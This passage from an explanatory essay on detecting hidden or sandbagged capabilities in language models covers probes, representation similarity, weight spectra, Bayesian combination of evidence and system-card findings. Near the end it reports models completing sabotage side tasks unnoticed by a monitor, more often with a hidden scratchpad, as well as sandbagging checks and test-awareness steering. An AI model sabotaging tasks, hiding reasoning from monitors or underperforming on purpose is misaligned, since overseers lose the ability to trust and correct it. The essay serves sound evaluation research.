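The product of the first two equations is J₁J₂(p − q)² = 0.0728. Dividing the last two by this removes J₁ and J₂:

p(1 − p) = 1.5625(p − q)²

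q(1 − q) = 0.5625(p − q)²

Subtracting the second line from the first gives (p − q)(1 − p − q) = (p − q)², so 1 − p − q = p − q and p = 0.5. Then 0.25 = 1.5625(p − q)², so p − q is 0.4 and q is 0.1. The probe's J₁ is 0.28/0.4 = 0.7. Its false-alarm rate is 0.55 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.2, so its specificity is 0.8 and its sensitivity is 0.9. The same steps give fine-tuning a specificity of 0.95 and a sensitivity of 0.7. The evaluator recovers all six values without knowing which cases were capable.

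A second solution has p − q = −0.4 and q = 0.9, which would make both tests worse than guessing. She has to rule it out with other evidence, for instance by trying the tests on a few locked models.

### When the tests err together

Now suppose the same abilities are hard for both tests to find. They still miss 10 and 30 percent of capable cases, but they miss 8 percent of them together instead of 3. In the first group, the cases in which both are negative rise from 395 to 420, and in the second from 687 to 692. An evaluator who still assumed independence would get these estimates:

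| | True value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Capable cases, first group | 50% | 45% |
| Capable cases, second group | 10% | 9% |
| Sensitivity of the probe | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Sensitivity of fine-tuning | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Specificity of the probe | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Specificity of fine-tuning | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The method counts about a tenth of the capable cases as incapable and makes both tests look more sensitive than they are. This is the worse direction for an error when the goal is to find hidden abilities. The error can't be detected from the tables, because the wrong estimates reproduce them exactly. A third test would help, because it would give fourteen degrees of freedom for eight unknowns, leaving six to check whether the assumption of independence fits. Even then, a kind of ability that all three tests miss would go undetected.

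The evaluator should therefore choose tests that work differently. A probe and a steering vector made from its weights would probably fail on the same cases, and so would two probes trained on the same stories. The probe and fine-tuning are a better pair, though both may fail when a model has only part of an ability. Also, 1,000 cases from ten models contain less information than 1,000 cases from separate models, so the estimates will be less certain than the number of cases suggests.

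Learned tools can all miss the same thing because of what they were trained on. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, studied activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about another model's activations. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to play a guessing game, each with a secret word such as "leaf" or "moon" that it could hint at but not say. Then they trained oracles on these copies' activations and asked the oracles for the secret word.

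In the clearest comparison, oracles were worst at reading a model's secret word when they had trained on a copy with the same secret. They named the word exactly in only 35 percent of cases, compared with 71 percent for oracles trained on a copy with a different secret and 94 percent for an oracle trained on the original model, which had no secret. When one model had two secrets, "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on "leaf" gave a low probability to "leaf" and a much higher one to "moon", and the oracle trained on "moon" did the reverse.

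A linear probe could still identify the secret from the oracle's own activations, so the information had not disappeared. Undoing the oracle's training in a group of middle layers partly restored its answers. Because the secret was present throughout that training, the oracle may have learned to ignore it. The experiments covered one base model and five words, and the differences were smaller with copies that had learned to refuse questions about their secret. Even so, two oracles with the same training could both miss an ability and give matching reports that it was absent. The evaluator should test each reader on abilities she has hidden herself, including some hidden in the kind of model the reader was trained on.

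### Hidden awareness in unresponsive patients

Neurologists have validated an internal measure in a similar situation. Some patients with severe brain injuries don't respond to speech, which could mean that they are unaware or that they can't move. Owen, Coleman and colleagues (2006), in *Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State*, asked one such patient to imagine playing tennis and then to imagine walking through the rooms of her home. The two tasks activated different areas of her brain. The patterns matched those of healthy volunteers given the same instructions, who served the same purpose as the models with known ability.

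Monti, Vanhaudenhuyse and colleagues (2010), in *Willful Modulation of Brain Activity in Disorders of Consciousness*, gave similar instructions to 54 patients, and five produced the expected activity. Further bedside examination found some sign of awareness in three of the five, so behavior eventually supported the scan for them but not for the other two. One patient also used the two kinds of imagery to answer yes-or-no questions about his life, and the researchers could check his answers against the facts. Correct answers are much stronger evidence of awareness than activity in the right area, because a familiar word might trigger some activity automatically.

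Healthy volunteers differ from patients, as locked models differ from natural ones, so researchers also needed to know how often the method works in injured brains. *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien et al., 2024) reports results from brain scans, recordings of electrical activity, or both. Of 241 patients with no visible response to commands, 60 responded in their brain activity. Of 112 patients who could visibly follow commands, only 43 showed a response in their brain activity. Because the method missed more than 60 percent of the patients known to be able to follow commands, a negative result is weak evidence that a silent patient is unaware.

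## Comparing capabilities across different models

Once the evaluator trusts her belief measure on one model, she will want to use it on others. Suppose it gives 58 for her own model and 74 for a rival, and someone asks which is better at predicting what mistaken people will do. The two readings come from different networks, so she can't assume they mean the same thing.

Activations from different models can't be matched number by number. One model may have 28 layers and vectors of 2,048 numbers, and another 60 layers and vectors of 8,192, so layer 20 is most of the way through the first and a third of the way through the second. Even two networks with the same architecture wouldn't match, because training starts from random weights, and rotating the activations at one layer and undoing the rotation in the next often leaves every answer unchanged. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020)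 notes that neurons in different networks have no natural correspondence. The 300th number might respond to absent characters in one model and to punctuation in another.

### When a score means the same thing in two groups

Psychologists have the same problem when they give a questionnaire in two countries. They look for measurement invariance, which *Lost in Translation* (2026) describes as the condition that both versions of a test measure the same thing. In a definition from Meredith (1993), it holds if

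P(score | ability, group) = P(score | ability).

Two test-takers of equal ability then have the same chance of getting any given score, whichever group they belong to.

*The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* distinguishes three levels of invariance. Suppose an evaluator's reading follows a straight line, reading = a + b × ability. Configural invariance requires only that the same items measure the ability in both groups, which here are two models. Metric invariance also requires the same b, and scalar invariance requires the same a as well. If b is 0.8 for both models, but a is 10 for the first and 26 for the second, a reading of 66 means an ability of 70 in the first model and 50 in the second. The evaluator can't use the readings to compare the models' levels of ability, but she can use them to compare changes, because a rise of 8 points in the reading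 means a rise of 10 points in ability for either model.

Language models can violate even the weakest assumptions of a test. *GYROval* (2026) reports a study by Meyer and others, who gave 29 psychological questionnaires to 56 models. These often include items with opposite meanings, such as "I worry a lot" and "I am usually relaxed". People who agree with one kind tend to disagree with the other (correlations of −0.69 to −0.82), but models that agreed with one kind tended to agree with the other as well (+0.61 to +0.81). Response bias, such as a habit of agreeing, explained 81 to 90 percent of the variation in the models' answers and 9 to 16 percent in people's.

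Some researchers consider strict invariance too demanding. *GYROval* cites an analysis in which an established index of human values fails the invariance test across countries, and the index's creator rejects the requirement. But the evaluator doesn't have a long record of results to justify a looser standard. Even her logit margins may not be in the same unit across models. *Lost in Translation* points out that tokenizers split the same content into different numbers of tokens in different languages, which makes probabilities hard to compare. The same problem can arise within a single language when two models use different tokenizers.

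### Comparing how models arrange the same stories

Researchers can avoid matching individual numbers by asking which inputs each model treats as similar. The most popular measure for this is centered kernel alignment (CKA), from *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). Let X be a table of one model's activations, with a row for each story and a column for each number in the vector, and let Y be the same for another model. After subtracting each column's average,

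CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result ranges from 0 to 1, and the two models can have vectors of different lengths. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains it as the cosine of the angle between two tables of similarities, one per model, that compare every input with every other.

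Here are three invented models that read four stories:

| Maxi believes | Setting | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | Kitchen | (1, 3) | 3 | (3, 1) |
| Blue | Garden | (1, −3) | −3 | (3, −1) |
| Green | Kitchen | (−1, 3) | 3 | (−3, 1) |
| Green | Garden | (−1, −3) | −3 | (−3, −1) |

Models A and C both encode Maxi's belief, and a linear probe could read it perfectly from either. Model B encodes only the setting. Yet the CKA of A and B is 36² / (36.2 × 36), or 0.99, while the CKA of A and C is (12² + 12²) / 36.2², or 0.22. CKA gives the most weight to the directions along which activations vary most, and model A's activations vary most with the setting. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) explains that rotations and changes of overall scale do not affect CKA, but other linear changes do, such as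 stretching one direction more than another. A later layer could easily undo such a stretch.

*Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) reports that CKA correctly matched the layers of networks that had the same architecture but were trained from different random weights, which older measures failed to do. But CKA could entirely miss the one ability an evaluator wants to compare.

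### Do capable models resemble each other?

If capable models generally had similar activations, an evaluator might be able to rate a model by how closely it resembled a strong one. Huh and others reported in 2024 that vision models that do better on other tasks resemble each other more. They proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models converge toward a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but says researchers don't agree on what the models are converging to.

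*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger models can look more alike for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. The similarity score CKA rises for unrelated activations as the vectors get longer relative to the number of inputs. With only two inputs, CKA is always 1. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. The number of chances for a lucky match grows from 144 with two 12-layer models to 3,600 with two 60-layer models.

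To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs of one model so that, for example, pictures no longer matched their captions. They repeated the whole analysis on many shuffles, including the search for the best layers, and took a high value of the shuffled scores (typically the 95th percentile) as a threshold τ. The calibrated score is

(observed − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if the observed score is below τ. If a pair of models scores 0.60 and the threshold is 0.50, the calibrated score is only 0.20.

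Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. CKA's correlation with the language model's capability was 0.86 before calibration and 0.45 after. A second measure counted how many of each input's 10 nearest neighbors were the same in both models, and its correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that as models become more capable, they become more similar in which inputs they place close together, but not in the distances between those inputs.

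Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) dispute that conclusion in *From Plato to Aristotle*. They argue that the correction for choosing the best layers can itself remove a trend. In the LLaMA-1 family, the correction changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers, in the middle or at the end of the network, the trend kept its direction after calibration. They consider it an open question whether models converge in their overall arrangement of inputs. Koepke and others found that the overlap between neighbors falls sharply on larger sets of inputs. Shi, Han and colleagues attribute at least part of this to the fixed number of neighbors, since an input's 10 nearest neighbors are closer to it in a larger set.

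Even if capable models converge, models with similar activations can give different answers. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared language models on 800 questions about mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. The average similarity of activations (CKA) between 14 models was 0.897 on questions that at most four of them got right, and 0.830 on questions that at least ten got right. Mathematics was the exception, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Pairs of models that gave different answers had a higher CKA (0.951) than pairs that gave the same answer (0.906).

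These high values may be inflated, because each group had only about 200 questions and the models' vectors are several times longer than that. In a separate baseline, untrained networks had an average CKA of 0.864 with each other, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. Such inflation should affect easy and hard questions about equally, though, so it doesn't obviously explain the difference between them. The result gives evaluators a good reason not to treat resemblance to a strong model as a sign of ability. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a related philosophical objection, that convergence may be a spurious correlation, and recommends studying representations through the tasks they serve.

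### Joining one model to another

Stitching does involve a task. A researcher runs an input through the early layers of one model, converts the activations with a small trained map, and feeds the result into the later layers of another model. The evaluator could join the first half of her own model to the second half of one that reliably solves the Maxi stories. If the combination answered correctly, her model's early layers would contain the information that the strong model's later layers use, and the fault would probably be in her model's later layers. Park and colleagues did something similar with their circle-drawing models, but they swapped parts between versions of one model and didn't need a map.

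*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) calls stitching a rigorous test of whether two models' representations are interchangeable. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) warns that a stitched model can exploit clues that neither original model had learned to use, because training the map rewards anything that helps. In the Maxi stories, the map might learn to pass on which cupboard comes first. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests stitching from a network with random weights as a control. If that combination also solves the stories, the map or the later layers are responsible for the success. The result also depends on where the models are joined. Usama and Chang cite experiments in which stitching worked at early layers and failed at late ones.

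A map can also carry a probe from one model to another. The evaluator runs both models on the same texts and finds the matrix M that minimizes

Σ ‖bᵢ − M aᵢ‖²,

where aᵢ is her model's activation vector for text i and bᵢ is the strong model's. She then applies M to her own model's activations and reads the result with a probe trained on the strong model. She needs no labels or answers from her own model, so deliberate wrong answers can't corrupt the probe.

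In the invented example, the map from model C to model A divides the first number by 3 and multiplies the second by 3. A's belief probe then works perfectly on C. The best map from model B to model A gives (0, 3) for the kitchen and (0, −3) for the garden, whatever Maxi believes, so the probe does no better than chance. This reveals the difference that CKA didn't detect. With real models, she has to test the map, as she would a probe, on texts she didn't use to fit it. If the belief probe fails, she should also transfer a probe for the chocolate's real location. If that one fails too, the map is probably bad.

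Probes transferred from one model to another have had modest success so far. Usama and Chang trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, then applied them to other models. The probes were right 66 percent of the time, compared with 62.9 percent for always predicting the more common outcome. Removing the directions the probes relied on changed only 1.5 to 5.5 percent of answers, so the answers apparently depended little on what the probes detected.

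Multiplying a steering vector v by M could transfer it to the second model in the same way. Usama and Chang cite work by Huang and others in which linear maps carried behavior from one language model to another. But M describes how ordinary activations correspond, and Shih and colleagues found that some steering vectors work only when they are far longer than any natural difference between activations. The second model may not respond to such a vector as the first did. If a transferred vector fails, the evaluator should build a new one from the second model's own activations before drawing any conclusion.

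### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. Each feature has a single activation for a given text but two directions, one for rebuilding each model's activations. If both directions are long, the models share the feature. If one is close to zero, the feature belongs mainly to the other model. The evaluator could train a crosscoder on her own model and the strong one, then check whether they share a feature for mistaken characters.

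*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reports that ordinary crosscoders almost never produce a feature that belongs to only one model, because training rewards features that help reconstruct both models' activations. It introduces a version that divides the feature dictionary in advance into three parts, one for each model alone and one for both. Features in one model's part can't help reconstruct the other model's activations, so training doesn't push them to be shared.

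This makes differences easier to find, but a feature in the strong model's part does not prove that the evaluator's model lacks the concept. Her model's part could contain the same concept under a different feature. Another training run might also give a different list, as with other sparse autoencoders. She can treat an exclusive feature as a suggestion of what to probe for in both models.

### Judging a model by its weights alone

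All these tools require running the models on some text. Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020), in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, tried to rank models without running them. This approach is attractive when test scores are suspect, because a model can't deliberately underperform if it isn't run.

For each weight matrix W, they computed the eigenvalues λ of WᵀW, which show how strongly the layer amplifies different directions. They then fitted a curve to the large eigenvalues, whose frequency falls roughly as λ^(−α). With α = 2, values ten times as large are 100 times as rare, and with α = 4 they are 10,000 times as rare. Their theory predicts that better training produces stronger correlations among the weights, which lead to more large eigenvalues and a smaller α. Their main measure is the average over layers of α log λ_max, where λ_max is a layer's largest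 eigenvalue. Lower values should mean a better model.

Ranking models by their weights worked well within families of vision models. Its correlation with the ranking by reported accuracy was 0.89 for 19 models in one family, and 0.93 to 1 in three smaller families of four to six models. The method failed when comparing two early OpenAI language models with the same number of layers. Lower scores are meant to indicate better models, but the original GPT scored 7.01 while GPT2-small, which had better training data, scored 9.62. Martin and colleagues traced this to some layers of GPT whose largest eigenvalues were abnormally small, though the α values alone did point to GPT as the poorly trained model. They advise caution when comparing very different architectures.

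Later tests gave mixed results. *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest* (2021) found a Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups of models disappears or reverses when researchers pool the groups. *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (2022) questioned the fitted curve itself. It accepted the simple power law in only one case among the fully connected layers it tested in large pretrained networks.

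Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, derived a new measure that needs only the last layer's weights. With the best choice of scale, it equals a constant plus

½ log(arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues / geometric mean).

The measure is lowest when all the eigenvalues are equal. Lower values correlated with higher accuracy, with coefficients of −0.71 among vision models, −0.66 among six Pythia language models and −0.77 among six Qwen3.5 models. With only six models, a random ranking would do at least as well as the Qwen result about 5 percent of the time. The six also differ greatly in size, so an evaluator would want to know whether the measure predicts accuracy better than size does. The measure did not correlate with accuracy among vision transformers, or among vision models that used dropout before the last layer.

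Even a reliable weight measure would describe a model's general quality. It couldn't show whether the model can predict where Maxi will look.

### Equal readings and unequal ability

The evaluator's own probe can also rank models wrongly. Suppose she tests three models whose true ability she knows because she locked them herself. These results are invented:

| | Model P | Model Q | Model R |
|---|---|---|---|
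| Score on Maxi stories with the password | 92 | 61 | 90 |
| Numbers in each activation vector | 2,048 | 8,192 | 4,096 |
| Probe's AUC at layer 20 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Probe's AUC at the best layer | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| AUC of the same kind of probe on random labels | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Probe's AUC on an untrained copy | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.57 |

At layer 20, probes on models P and Q get the same AUC, although P is far more capable. Q's vectors have four times as many dimensions, so its probe has more weights it can use to memorize labels. The high AUCs on random labels and on the untrained copy suggest that much of Q's 0.90 AUC doesn't come from anything Q learned in training.

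Models P and R have nearly the same ability, but at layer 20 their AUCs are 0.90 and 0.71. Layer 20 is late in P, which has 28 layers, and early in R, which has 60. When the evaluator chooses the best layer for each model on her training plots, the difference disappears.

Subtracting the untrained copy's AUC from the AUC at the best layer gives 0.33 for P, 0.13 for Q and 0.34 for R, which puts the models in roughly the right order. These differences don't show that P has two and a half times Q's ability, because an AUC can't exceed 1 and a model with a high baseline has less room to improve on it. The gap between what a model encodes and what it outputs also varies between models, as Gekhman and colleagues found with hidden knowledge in Gemma and Llama, so one correction can't be applied to every model.

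### Comparisons an evaluator can defend

The safest approach is to compare each model with its own controls first. Suppose reversing the encoded belief moves the logit margin by 2 in one model and by 6 in another, while random changes of the same size move it by 0.2 and 3. The effect is then 10 times the control in the first model and only twice the control in the second, so there is much clearer evidence that the first model uses the belief, even though its raw effect is a third as large. The evaluator can report each model's result without claiming that the first uses the belief five times as much. The controls must be well chosen, because a poor choice of comparison misled the auditors about an honest model in the auditing game.

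She can also compare the models in a unit that means the same for both, such as the number of solved stories each needs in fine-tuning before it gets 90 of 100 new ones right. If one model needs 5 and the other 500, the first is closer to having the ability under that training procedure. Each model may need a different learning rate, so she should try the same number of rates on both.

Comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version avoids many of these problems. The two have the same layers and vector lengths, and light fine-tuning often leaves the axes nearly unchanged. The same is true of checkpoints, the copies saved during training. *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how the developers of a Polish language model tracked α across checkpoints to find layers that might be under- or over-trained.

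The evaluator still has to check that fine-tuning hasn't changed the directions that the probes read. Suppose a belief probe trained on the base model gets an AUC of 0.91 there and 0.60 on the fine-tuned version. To test whether fine-tuning removed the information, she can train a new probe on the fine-tuned version. If the new probe gets 0.90, the model still encodes the belief and only its direction has changed. If the new probe also gets 0.60, while a probe for the chocolate's real location works as well as before, she has good evidence that the model no longer encodes Maxi's belief in a form that a linear probe can read at that layer.

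## Combining internal and behavioral evidence into an estimate

The evaluator's own model scored 52 on the Maxi stories, but her belief measure suggests that it tracks what Maxi believes. She can combine these results with Bayes' theorem if she can estimate how often each would occur in models that have the ability and in models that don't.

She first fixes the claim, which is that some prompt that doesn't explain how to solve the stories gets the model to 90. Before testing, she gives this a probability of 30 percent, because about three in ten similar models turned out to have the ability. A model with the ability would score below 60 on her test 20 percent of the time, and a model without it 95 percent of the time. Her internal measure gives a positive sign for 80 percent of capable models (its sensitivity) and for 20 percent of incapable ones (its false-positive rate). All of these numbers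 are invented. In 1,000 models like hers, she would expect:

| | Have the ability | Lack it | Share that have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| Low score | 60 | 665 | 8% |
| Low score, positive internal sign | 48 | 133 | 27% |
| Low score, negative internal sign | 12 | 532 | 2% |

The calculation is shorter with odds, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

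(0.3 / 0.7) × (0.2 / 0.95) × (0.8 / 0.2) = 0.36,

which is a probability of 0.36/1.36, or 27 percent. The positive sign makes the odds four times as high, but the model still probably lacks the ability, because incapable models with low scores outnumber capable ones by 11 to 1. The low score and the positive sign nearly cancel out, which leaves her close to the 30 percent she started with.

The final estimate depends heavily on the starting probability. The same evidence lowers a starting probability of 10 percent to 9 percent, and one of 60 percent to 56 percent. An evaluator should report how much each result changed the odds, so readers can apply that change to their own starting probability.

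### Uncertain error rates and shared failures

The evaluator doesn't know her measure's error rates exactly. Suppose she got them by testing it on 20 locked models that have the ability and 20 models that lack it, and the measure flagged 16 of the first group and 4 of the second. The 95 percent intervals are wide, from 0.56 to 0.94 for the sensitivity and from 0.06 to 0.44 for the false-positive rate. The table shows how her estimate changes under different assumptions:

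| Assumption about the internal measure | After a positive sign | After a negative sign |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 0.8, false-positive rate 0.2 | 27% | 2% |
| Both at the good end of their intervals | 59% | 0.6% |
| Both at the bad end | 10% | 7% |
| Even chance that it is useless for her kind of model | 14% | 5% |
| Finds only 30% of capable models that score low | 12% | 7% |

The two rates are unlikely to both be at the same end of their intervals. The fourth row may be more realistic, since she tested the measure on locked models and her model may differ from those. If the measure is useless for her kind of model, it gives a positive result half the time whether or not the ability is there. Averaging that case with the one where the measure works as well as it did on the locked models gives a sensitivity of 0.65 and a false-positive rate of 0.35.

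In the last row, the internal measure tends to miss the same capable models that the test misses. In the first calculation, the measure found 80 percent of capable models whatever their score. But training that makes a model answer badly may also change the activations the probe reads. The measure might then find 222 of the 240 capable models that score well but only 18 of the 60 that score badly. That is still 80 percent overall, but a negative result from the measure now lowers her estimate only from 8 to 7 percent. She therefore needs the measure's sensitivity on capable models that fail the test. Locked models are more useful for estimating this than models that answer normally.

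Adding a second probe creates a similar problem. If she treated two positive probes as independent, she would multiply the odds by four twice and get 59 percent. If the second probe always agrees with the first, it adds no information, and the estimate stays at 27 percent. For two probes trained on the same stories, the right estimate is probably somewhere in between. For example, if 72 percent of capable models and 12 percent of incapable ones trigger both probes, the estimate is 35 percent.

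### Floors and ceilings

Good performance sets a lower bound on what a model can do. If a new prompt gets the model to answer correctly on 90 of 100 new stories, the evaluator no longer needs to estimate a probability for her claim, whatever the probe shows. Allowing for luck, the model's true success rate on such stories is at least about 82 percent. This bound applies only to the conditions she used, and only if she has ruled out shortcuts such as always naming the cupboard where the chocolate started.

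A positive internal sign doesn't establish a minimum level of capability, because a model can encode information without using it. But it can justify more work on elicitation. Suppose the evaluator follows it with brief fine-tuning, which succeeds with 70 percent of capable models and 5 percent of incapable ones. If the two tests' errors are independent, her estimate of the probability that the model is capable rises from 27 to 83 percent if fine-tuning succeeds and falls to 10 percent if it fails. She would learn much more from either result than from another probe trained on the same stories.

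A negative result from an internal measure puts an upper limit on the estimate only if the measure rarely misses the kind of ability in question. If the false-positive rate is 0.2, the measure would need a sensitivity of about 0.91 to lower the probability that the model has the ability from 8 percent to below 1 percent. To show that sensitivity with 95 percent confidence, the measure would have to find the ability in all 32 of 32 locked models. Even that would be evidence only about models that hide the ability in the same way as those 32.

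Developers also use behavior to estimate the upper limit of what a model can do, by testing it under unusually favorable conditions. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's testing, reports results on SHADE-Arena, a test that gives a model an ordinary task and a harmful side task while a second model monitors it for suspicious behavior. Opus 4.6 completed the side task unnoticed in 18 percent of attempts when the monitor could read its reasoning, and in 46 percent when it could plan on a scratchpad hidden from the monitor. Anthropic treats the 46 percent as an approximate upper bound. It had little confidence in the result of another test, which measured the model's ability to undermine safety checks, because the testing had clearly failed to bring out the model's full ability.

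A model can exceed a ceiling of this kind when given a better prompt. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an automated search for prompts on LinuxArena, a similar test in which the model operates a real Linux machine. The prompts it found markedly raised the rate of undetected sabotage for every model in the comparison except Claude Sonnet 5, so the other models' earlier rates had been lower partly because of the prompts.

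### What to report

A bare "27 percent" would be of little use to anyone who wanted to check it. The evaluator can report her result under six headings:

| Heading | What she might write |
|---|---|
| Claim | Some prompt that doesn't explain how to solve the stories gets the model to 90 of 100 new ones. Probability 27 percent, starting from 30 percent. |
| Conditions | Final version of the model, 12 prompts, one-word answers. Access to activations but not to training. Five working days. |
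| Measure | A linear probe for Maxi's belief, with the layer chosen on 20 plots and tested on 10 others, and the change in the logit margin when she reverses the belief. |
| Controls | Random labels, a classifier that sees only the text, random changes of equal size, and a probe for the chocolate's real location. |
| Validation | Positive for 16 of 20 locked copies of an open model, and for 4 of 20 models without the ability. Not tested on models that hold back for reasons of their own. |
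| What would overturn it | Upward: a prompt that gets 90. Downward: reversing the belief has no effect on new plots, or fine-tuning fails here but works on the locked copies. |

Evaluators can easily neglect the validation heading because a convincing explanation of a model's internals can seem like proof. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) treats describing what a component does and testing that description as separate steps. If the test fails, researchers have to change either the description or the way they divided the network into components. Under the last heading, the evaluator commits to a result that would prove her wrong, and does so before anyone has looked for it.

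### Who has the necessary access

The evaluator's methods require different kinds of access:

| What she wants to do | What she needs |
|---|---|
| Test prompts | Ordinary use of the model, preferably a version without refusals |
| Compute logit margins | Scores or probabilities for the answer tokens |
| Train a probe | Permission to read activations |
| Ablate, patch or steer | Permission to read and change activations |
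| See what light training recovers | The weights, or a training service |
| Test her measure on locked copies of the model | Permission to train copies and read their activations |

The last row is the most demanding. A developer could let an outside evaluator read a model's activations and train copies of it through a separate service, but she couldn't validate her probe on that model if the service hid the copies' activations. She would have to validate it on an open model instead, as in her report, and assume that the error rates carry over.

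Developers have full access to their own models, as does anyone with the hardware to run a model whose weights are public. Outside evaluators of closed models usually have much less. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) distinguishes four levels of access. Black-box access covers only inputs and outputs, and grey-box access adds limited views of the internals, such as activations or token probabilities. De facto white-box access lets evaluators run any analysis but not copy the weights, and white-box access has no restrictions. Tlaie and Farrell report that most outside assessments are black-box.

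The main obstacle is security, since anyone who stole the weights would have the model. Tlaie and Farrell would prefer evaluators to work at the developer's site, but they think this is unfeasible as a general system because no international body has the authority to organize inspections. For remote work, they think computing on encrypted data is far from ready for large language models. They consider secure hardware that hides a computation from the machine's owner more promising, but when they wrote, nobody knew whether it could handle models with billions of parameters.

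*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* relates these levels of access to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires "appropriate" access without defining it. The paper proposes that the middle level, which includes reading some activations and fine-tuning on custom data, should count as the state of the art, and that changing activations should belong to a more innovative level above it. An evaluator at the middle level could therefore train a probe but might not be able to test whether the model uses what the probe finds.

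Evaluators' time is also limited. Under the code, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. The team in the auditing game misjudged most of the models after a first phase of about a week.

### What internal evidence has changed in practice

Anthropic used internal evidence to check whether Claude Opus 4.6 was underperforming on the laboratory protocol and molecular cloning parts of LAB-Bench, a test of practical biology knowledge. While the model took the test, researchers used steering vectors to steer it away from test awareness and, separately, from refusal. Neither intervention had a significant effect on the scores, so the check gave Anthropic no reason to revise them.

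This null result is weak evidence that the model isn't sandbagging. When Anthropic applied one of the test-awareness vectors in a different evaluation, about blackmail, the model almost stopped mentioning that it was being tested, but signs of that awareness remained fairly common in its activations. Similar steering also barely helped the sandbagging Llama model in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, though that model was following an instruction, and one that sandbags only when it recognizes a test might respond differently. If such steering raised the scores of 20 percent of sandbagging models and 5 percent of honest ones, a null result would lower an 8 percent suspicion of sandbagging only to about 7 percent. The result would be stronger evidence if the same vectors had restored the scores of a version of Opus trained to fail LAB-Bench.

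Removing refusals made a clearer difference. Anthropic compared versions of Opus 4.6 from different points in training and looked for tasks on which later versions did worse. On three tasks about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, later versions scored lower because they refused, and a version trained without safeguards scored highly. An evaluator who relied on the refusing versions would have underestimated the model, and could have discovered this just by testing a different version.

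For later models, Anthropic has mainly used internals to study what a model intends. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a tool that translates activations into short phrases. In one bookkeeping task, the model reported a total that counted a receipt twice. As it did so, the tool produced phrases about a lenient grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned a grader. Such findings help assess the model's honesty and test awareness, but they don't measure how well it can do bookkeeping.

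To look for sandbagging on dangerous-capability tests, Anthropic had another model read 850 of Opus 5's transcripts. It flagged 18, and in 16 of those Opus 5 had found a way to get more points but decided using it would be cheating. The same kind of check on 800 Mythos 5.1 transcripts found no sandbagging. These audits examine only what a model writes, and Anthropic had acknowledged in the Opus 4.6 card that its checks could easily miss subtle sandbagging that the model never puts into words.

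Anthropic used test results and a comparison with another model to decide whether Opus 5 could help experts develop new chemical or biological weapons. Opus 5 did about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on the automated tests, and slightly better on some, but Anthropic had other evidence that Mythos 5 was stronger in this area and concluded that Opus 5 was below the threshold. Such a comparison puts an upper limit on the new model's ability only if the new model is no better at anything relevant. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises this objection to Anthropic's earlier decision to treat Opus 4.8 as no more capable than Claude Mythos Preview, although Opus 4.8 had done better on two of the chemical and biological tests.

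The Opus 4.6 card also describes a case where internals helped explain a wrong answer. During training, the model repeatedly worked out that a triangle had an area of 24 and then wrote 48. Researchers traced the 48 to a feature that was already active while the model read the problem. The answer key was wrong, so training had rewarded 48 more highly, and the model had apparently memorized it. A benchmark with the correct key would have marked 48 wrong, even though the model could solve the problem. Its written reasoning already contained the right answer, so the internals were needed only to explain the mistake. Anthropic reported the case in its discussion of the model's welfare and did not use it to revise an estimate of mathematical ability.
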